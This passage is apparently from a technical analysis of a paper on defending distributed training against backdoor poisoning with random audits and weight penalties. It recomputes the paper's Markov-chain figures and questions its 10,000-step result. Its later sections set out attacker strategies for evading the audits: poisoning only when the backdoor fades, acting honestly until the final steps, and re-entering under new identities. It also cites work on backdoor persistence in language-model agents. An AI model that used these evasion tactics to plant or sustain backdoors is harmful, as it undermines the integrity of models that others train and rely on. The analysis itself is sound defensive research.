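After removal, the chain returns to the state one malicious step short of activation. Reactivation takes 1/p steps on average in the best case and 1/p^τ in the worst. Writing μ_I′ for this time, the long-run share of steps with an active backdoor is:

P = μ_A / (μ_A + μ_I′)

Suppose half the steps are malicious, τ is 10 and π is 5. Removal takes six honest steps in a row, so μ_A is (1 − 1/64) / (1/128), or 126 steps. Reactivation takes 2 steps in the best case and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the worst:

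Best case: 126 / (126 + 2) = 98.4%

Worst case: 126 / (126 + 1,024) = 11.0%

These match the published percentages, but the published table gives 20 and 2,046 steps as the reactivation times, when they are actually the times needed to plant the backdoor from scratch.

| Malicious share of steps | τ | π | Backdoor active, attacker's best case | Backdoor active, attacker's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
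| 50% | 10 | 5 | 98.4% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 46.9% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 68.6% | 0.02% |

The best-case formula simplifies to 1 − q^(π+1), the probability that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious. A backdoor that survives many honest steps therefore needs only an occasional malicious step to stay active.

### Why rejecting 9% achieves so little

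The owner audits 10% of steps and detects 90% of the malicious steps it audits, so it rejects 9% of all malicious steps. If half the trainers are malicious, the share of steps that add poison falls from 50% to 45.5%.

For the image classifier in their experiments, Seddik and colleagues estimated that τ is 2 and π is 27. Honest trainers then need 28 steps in a row to remove the backdoor. With no audits, the formula gives an expected wait of about 537 million steps for such a run. With 9% rejection, the wait is about 53 million steps, still far longer than the main test, which lasted 10,000.

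Rejection would help more against a backdoor that takes longer to plant. With τ at 10 and π at 5, the same audits would lower the worst-case figure from 11% to about 3%, but the best-case figure would still be 97%.

Random audits are also likely to miss an attacker who needs few steps. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding a single bad step, 23% of finding at least one of five and 41% of finding at least one of ten. In the scheme with 9% rejection, two malicious steps are both accepted 83% of the time.

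Without penalties, the owner would have to reject between 91% (in the attacker's worst case) and 99% (in the attacker's best case) of malicious steps to keep the backdoor inactive 90% of the time. An audit that misses one malicious step in ten would fall short of even the lower figure, because it would reject only 90% of malicious steps even if the owner checked every step.

### How penalties change the odds

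The owner gives each trainer a weight and selects trainers in proportion to their weights. When an audit catches a trainer, the owner multiplies its weight by 1 − S, where S is the penalty. With S at 0.2, a trainer that starts at 1 drops to 0.8 after one detection and to about 0.51 after three. The chance of selecting a malicious trainer is:

p = W_mal / (W_mal + W_hon)

W_mal and W_hon are the total weights of the malicious and honest trainers. If attackers keep poisoning, the owner keeps catching some of them, and W_mal approaches zero. Seddik and colleagues conclude that the probability of an active backdoor also approaches zero, however few steps the owner audits.

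Unlike an excluded neighbour, a penalised trainer still receives work, but less often. The rejection rate stays at 9% while the number of malicious steps falls.

The guarantee concerns training without end. A real training run ends, so the result depends on how quickly the penalties take effect.

### The result after 10,000 steps

In the main test, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attackers put a 3×3-pixel patch on 30% of the images in each malicious batch to make the model label dogs as birds. The figures are averages over ten runs.

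| Training | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defence | 99.8% | 79.7% | 184.9 s |
| 100 trainers, honest dilution only | 99.5% | 80.1% | 184.7 s |
| 100 trainers, audits and penalties | 7.2% | 80.1% | 192.5 s |

Honest dilution alone had almost no effect on final attack success when half the trainers were malicious. With audits and penalties, attack success fell below 50% and stayed there, and clean accuracy did not fall. The audits took 5.2 seconds, adding 2.8% to the training time. This is close to the expected increase of about 3%, because one step in ten is checked and each check takes 30% as long as a training step.

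The experiment did not test audits without penalties, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from each. Under the chain's logic, almost all of it should have come from the penalties.

### The penalties look too slow

A rough calculation shows how much work the malicious trainers should have lost. Let w be the average weight of a malicious trainer, with honest trainers fixed at 1. At each step, the owner selects a malicious trainer with probability w/(1 + w) and catches it 9% of the time. A detection removes 20% of the weight of one trainer in fifty, so if their weights stay equal, w after t steps satisfies:

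1/w − ln w = 1 + 0.00036t

After 10,000 steps, w is about 0.30, so malicious trainers still receive 0.30/1.30, or about 23%, of selections. If their weights drift apart by chance, this share falls by only one or two percentage points.

The slow decline makes sense because the owner divides the work among 100 trainers. On average, each trainer performs about 100 steps in the run, and the owner audits about ten of them. The owner would catch a malicious trainer only about six times, because the trainer gets less work as its weight falls.

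With τ = 2 and π = 27, the steady-state formula gives the following predictions for these shares, allowing for the 9% of malicious steps that audits reject.

| Step | Malicious share of selections | Backdoor active, attacker's worst case | Backdoor active, attacker's best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 46% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 99% | 99.9% |
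| 50,000 | 6% | 16% | 78% |

The formula predicts how often attack success is at least 50%, whereas the test measured average attack success. If attack success were at or above 50% for more than 14.4% of the time, the average would exceed 7.2%, even if attack success were zero the rest of the time. The measured average of 7.2% therefore conflicts with the prediction of 99%.

The prediction would fall to 14.4% only if malicious trainers supplied at most about 5% of the accepted steps, even in the attacker's worst case. With a 20% penalty, reaching that share would take around 50,000 steps, but Seddik and colleagues describe a rapid collapse within a run of 10,000.

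The shorter test agrees better with the calculation. It ran for 1,000 steps with the same audits and penalty, and with half the trainers malicious. Attack success stayed close to its maximum. By the end of the test, the penalties would have lowered the malicious share only from 50% to about 46%.

A stronger penalty in the main test could explain the difference. If a caught trainer kept 20% of its weight instead of losing 20%, malicious trainers would receive about 4% of selections after 10,000 steps. Under the formula, the backdoor could then be active from about 5% to 63% of the time, a range that includes the measured result. Nothing in the published description suggests that the main test used this stronger penalty.

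Honest training may also remove the backdoor faster than the chain assumes. At a 23% malicious share, though, two honest steps would have to do what the chain assumes takes 28, and even that would be enough only in the attacker's worst case. Seddik and colleagues saw honest training suppress the backdoor intermittently even without audits, which hints that the chain underestimates its effect. They don't report whether attack success fell below 50% on those occasions, and it was 99.5% in the final results.

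The paper also doesn't report the malicious share over time, which would show whether the penalties worked faster than expected. The 7.2% was measured, but the published model does not explain it.

### Stronger penalties and mistaken ones

Permanent exclusion after one detection would work much faster. By the same rough calculation, the malicious share would fall to about 6% after 2,000 steps and 1% after 3,000.

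*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) tested such a rule with sixteen participants who trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in parallel. Seven of them tried to disrupt training, though not to plant a backdoor. At every step, randomly chosen participants repeated others' calculations, and the group banned anyone caught cheating. The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps of the start of their attack. Every attacker took part in every step, so each could be checked far more often than one of 100 trainers taking turns.

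False accusations do more harm when penalties are harsh. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a replay check rejects honest training because different processors round numbers differently. The rate was below 0.5% when the training set-up stayed fixed and at most 1.1% when the same limits were reused in other set-ups. If the owner's audits rejected 1.1% of the honest steps they checked, exclusion after one detection would remove about ten of the fifty honest trainers in 10,000 steps. With a 20% penalty, ten such mistakes would reduce the honest group's total weight by only about 4%.

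### What the owner has to control

The scheme needs a trusted owner who selects the trainers, runs the audits and keeps the weights. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure and suggest replacing the owner with a consensus protocol. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid a trusted auditor by having participants jointly choose auditors at random. If one participant accuses another, everyone repeats the disputed calculation, and the group bans the accuser if the accusation is false. Their method requires all participants to have the same training data, so it would not suit hospitals that want to keep their records private.

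Each trainer must also keep the same identity throughout training. If a penalised trainer could return under a new name with full weight, the malicious share would stay near 50%, and the 9% rejection rate would be the only defence left. Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring newcomers to complete many honest calculations before their contributions count, which ties an attacker's influence to its computing power. Financial deposits could also discourage new identities. Su and colleagues use deposits to make cheating unprofitable under random audits, which add 14.3% to total computation.

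Open training projects already keep records of this kind. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how participants trained a language model together over the internet. In each round, a validator tests some of the participants, and it keeps a ranking that carries over between rounds. Participants work in parallel, and the validator scales their contributions to a typical size so that no single contribution dominates the average.

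A lasting record is less useful against attackers who poison only when necessary. In the chain with π at 27, one accepted malicious step in every 28 is enough to maintain an active backdoor. Attackers can test the current model whenever they receive it, so they could behave honestly until the backdoor starts to fade. If they waited for 20 clean steps before poisoning again, the owner would catch them about 45 times in 10,000 steps, compared with about 300 if they always poisoned. They would still receive about 46% of selections at the end. Seddik and colleagues don't report testing this strategy.

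These results assume that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could avoid every penalty until near the end. Suppose half the trainers are malicious, and they behave honestly until 28 steps remain, then poison whenever selected. Even in their worst case, with 9% of their steps rejected, they have about a 99% chance of getting the two consecutive malicious steps they need. Too few steps would then remain for honest training to remove the backdoor.

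If the backdoor does fade that quickly, the owner could guard against this by running the last 28 steps itself. Some backdoors last far longer, though. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,000 clean updates reduced attack success on three language models from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A single number such as π also may not describe the fading well. Souly and colleagues compared two backdoors, and the one that faded faster at first was the stronger after 3,000 clean steps.
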